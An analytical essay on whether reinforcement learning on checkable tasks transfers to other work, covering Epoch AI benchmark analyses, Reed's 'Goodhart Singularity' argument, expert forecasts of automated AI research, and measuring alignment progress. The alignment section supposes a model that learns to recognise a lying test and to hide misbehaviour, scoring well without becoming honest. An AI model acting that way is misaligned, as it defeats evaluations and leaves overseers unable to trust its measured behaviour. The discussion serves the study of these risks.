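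Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to find a few weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for most of the differences between models. A single sum, with a positive weight on every benchmark, accounts for about half of the variation. The article describes two kinds of world that would produce this result. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives all the scores, so improving it raises them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on each because customers want all of them.

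The correlations can't show which of the two possibilities is true, because scores would rise together in both cases. Differences in release date alone would also produce much of the pattern. Epoch AI points out that some benchmarks include models released years apart, and those models would rank similarly on almost any test.

The second weighted sum is slightly better evidence. It is high for models that do well on long computer tasks but poorly on vision and advanced mathematics, and the five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this didn't make its models exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI sees this as weak evidence for the contingent world, since the second sum is barely distinguishable from noise. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and an Anthropic mathematician has since proved the Riemann hypothesis with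 Claude. That may reflect better transfer or a decision to train more on mathematics, and outsiders can't tell which.

To get around this problem, Epoch AI made *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026), a test that developers would struggle to prepare for. It contains 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game, each with one best move. Epoch AI hasn't published the game's name, the prompt or any example positions. Models have still improved at it, and Epoch AI thinks developers probably didn't train them on this game during reinforcement learning. Models also do nearly as well on MirrorCode in rare programming languages as in common ones.

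These results count against the view that models improve only at the exact tasks they are trained on. But the game is well known, so the models' training data probably included text about it, and training on chess or other puzzles may have helped. Each position also has a correct answer, so the test is good evidence of transfer from one checkable task to another.

Evidence from other games is also hard to interpret. In Epoch AI's October 2026 report on the card game Slay the Spire, the best models win more than 90% of games at the easiest setting, though only months earlier they could barely win at all. Nobody outside the AI companies knows whether they trained the models on this game. In another Epoch AI test, based on a long board game, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch AI has since banned.

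### How much improvement people expect

Informed guesses about how much training on checkable tasks improves uncheckable work vary widely. In one online discussion, a sceptic guessed that the proportional improvement on unverified tasks would be less than 10% of the improvement on verified ones. Another participant guessed that training on checkable tasks would take three to ten times as many examples as direct training to reach the same performance on closely related work, such as comparing the clarity of two proofs after training on olympiad problems.

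The two guesses are closer than they sound, because the first compares gains and the second compares amounts of training. Suppose that direct training on 100 tasks improves a skill by 10 points, and every tenfold increase in tasks adds another 10. Direct training on 10,000 tasks would then add 30 points. If indirect training needs ten times as many tasks for the same gain, 10,000 checkable tasks would add as much as 1,000 direct ones, or 20 points, so two-thirds of the benefit would carry over. If the benefit were instead proportional to the number of tasks, only a tenth would carry over.

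The available measurements don't settle the question. Huan and colleagues' index is close to the sceptic's measure, and comes to 29% with CoQA or 5% without it, but it covers tasks that have answer keys. Yin and colleagues' results don't fit a fixed multiple, since a model trained on 46 times as many checkable prompts was still far behind one trained directly on chat. But the second guess may still be right about proof clarity, which is much closer to olympiad mathematics than ordinary conversation is.

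The sceptic also pointed out that researchers can't calculate how much improvement carried over in any commercial model without knowing which tasks the developer trained it on, and companies keep this secret.

### Reed's isolated data centre

Many forecasts of very rapid AI progress depend on transfer. They start with AI systems that can do AI research, which then build better AI systems, which soon surpass people at everything else. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, accepts that AI may automate AI research but denies that the rest will quickly follow. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. The argument has five steps:

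1. A model becomes good at most things only by practising them.
2. AI companies lack the data that their models would need to practise most kinds of work.
3. Learning more from each example doesn't help when there are no examples.
4. Simulations can't fill the gap, because AI researchers can't tell whether a simulation is accurate if they don't yet understand the task. Some facts, such as what customers will buy, also don't exist until people make their choices.
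5. The data will therefore come only from using AI throughout the economy, which takes time.

Reed thinks programming is an exception because the code on the internet is the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet has descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the work. Reed compares training a model on that material to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. A data centre full of AI researchers, cut off from the economy, would keep raising its test scores without getting much better at anything the tests don't measure.

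Reed's evidence for the first step, a claim about transfer, is indirect. Mechanize, a company that sells environments, describes an engineer spending a week on an environment to fix one weakness in a model. Reed also thinks that if reinforcement learning transferred well, AI companies would have demonstrated it by now. But as Epoch AI points out, a company might buy specialised environments even if transfer were excellent. Epoch AI's secret game also suggests that models can improve at some things without practising them directly.

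Step 4 is stronger because it would hold even if transfer were perfect. A brilliant reasoner can't work out what millions of customers want without some information about them. This limits how much AI could learn about business or politics in isolation, but it hardly affects mathematics, and it affects AI research only where the goal is to please users. AI companies also already have contact with the economy, since people use their models for work. Reed claims that the arrival of superintelligence in most fields will depend on how fast people put AI to use, not that superintelligence is impossible.

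Experts disagree about how far automated research would go. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) describes a July 2025 workshop where participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that levels off much earlier. They also started from different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data may not resolve the disagreement. For example, people who believe that gains transfer strongly between tasks will take a jump in coding scores as a sign of progress everywhere, while others will see only better coding.

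### What the advances in mathematics changed

Reed names Dwarkesh Patel as an ally because Patel had argued that an explosion in AI's abilities would require widespread use of AI. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. But in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published that November, Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

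Mathematics supports the first forecast better than the second. The 2026 proofs show how far AI can get on very hard problems when a program can check the result. AI research has many checkable goals, such as training a model faster or reaching a lower loss, so even weak transfer might be enough to automate much of it. Matching the best experts in every field by 2030 would also require progress in work with no verifier, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is only indirect evidence of such progress. The evidence would be stronger if the advances in mathematics had come from general training, with little specialised practice, but the companies haven't published enough for outsiders to know whether they did.

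The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published later that month, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040. The two forecasts aren't exactly comparable, since automating all work may take longer than building AI that matches the best experts. But weak transfer would make a date closer to Erdil's more likely, because developers would have to find data and graders for one field after another.

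### Alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, and much of it is hard to check. If AI speeds up only research with measurable results, AI could become more capable much faster than people learn to make it safe. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) raises this concern, arguing that safety may be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure. One reason it gives is that an AI system might hide its misbehaviour.

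Some alignment work can be scored, and an AI agent could improve that score in the same way that agents in PostTrainBench improve a model's programming. Suppose a test has 1,000 situations designed to elicit lies from a model, and the model lies in 100 of them. An agent tries hundreds of training methods and finds one that reduces this to 10. The model may have become more honest, or it may have learned to recognise the test. Its score rises from 90% to 99% in both cases, so an agent rewarded for the score earns the same reward whether or not the model is more honest.

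A second, hidden test would help only if the model couldn't recognise that one as well. Alignment researchers would also have to judge, without a score to go by, whether the hidden test was realistic and whether lying in conversation was the right danger to study.

An experiment in which agents raise an alignment score would show only that they can do the measurable part of the job. To show that the training also improves work that can't be scored, researchers would have to train agents on scored alignment problems and then ask experts to judge their work on problems without a score, preferably without telling the experts which agents had been trained this way. The experts would also need to agree with one another, which was difficult for the AI safety researchers who scored proposals for *TASTE*.

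*TASTE* also gives a rough idea of how much judgement current models have gained from all their training. Even the best model, Claude Fable 5, was only slightly better than guessing at picking the proposals that experts preferred. The result doesn't show how much of that small lead came from checkable tasks, because Anthropic may also have trained the model on research judgements.

Companies could collect better evidence from their own work. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies separately track how much AI speeds up safety research and capabilities research. The simplest methods are tests of AI research skills and staff surveys. Randomised trials that compare people with AI would take much more effort, but would not rely on researchers' own impressions of how much AI helps them.
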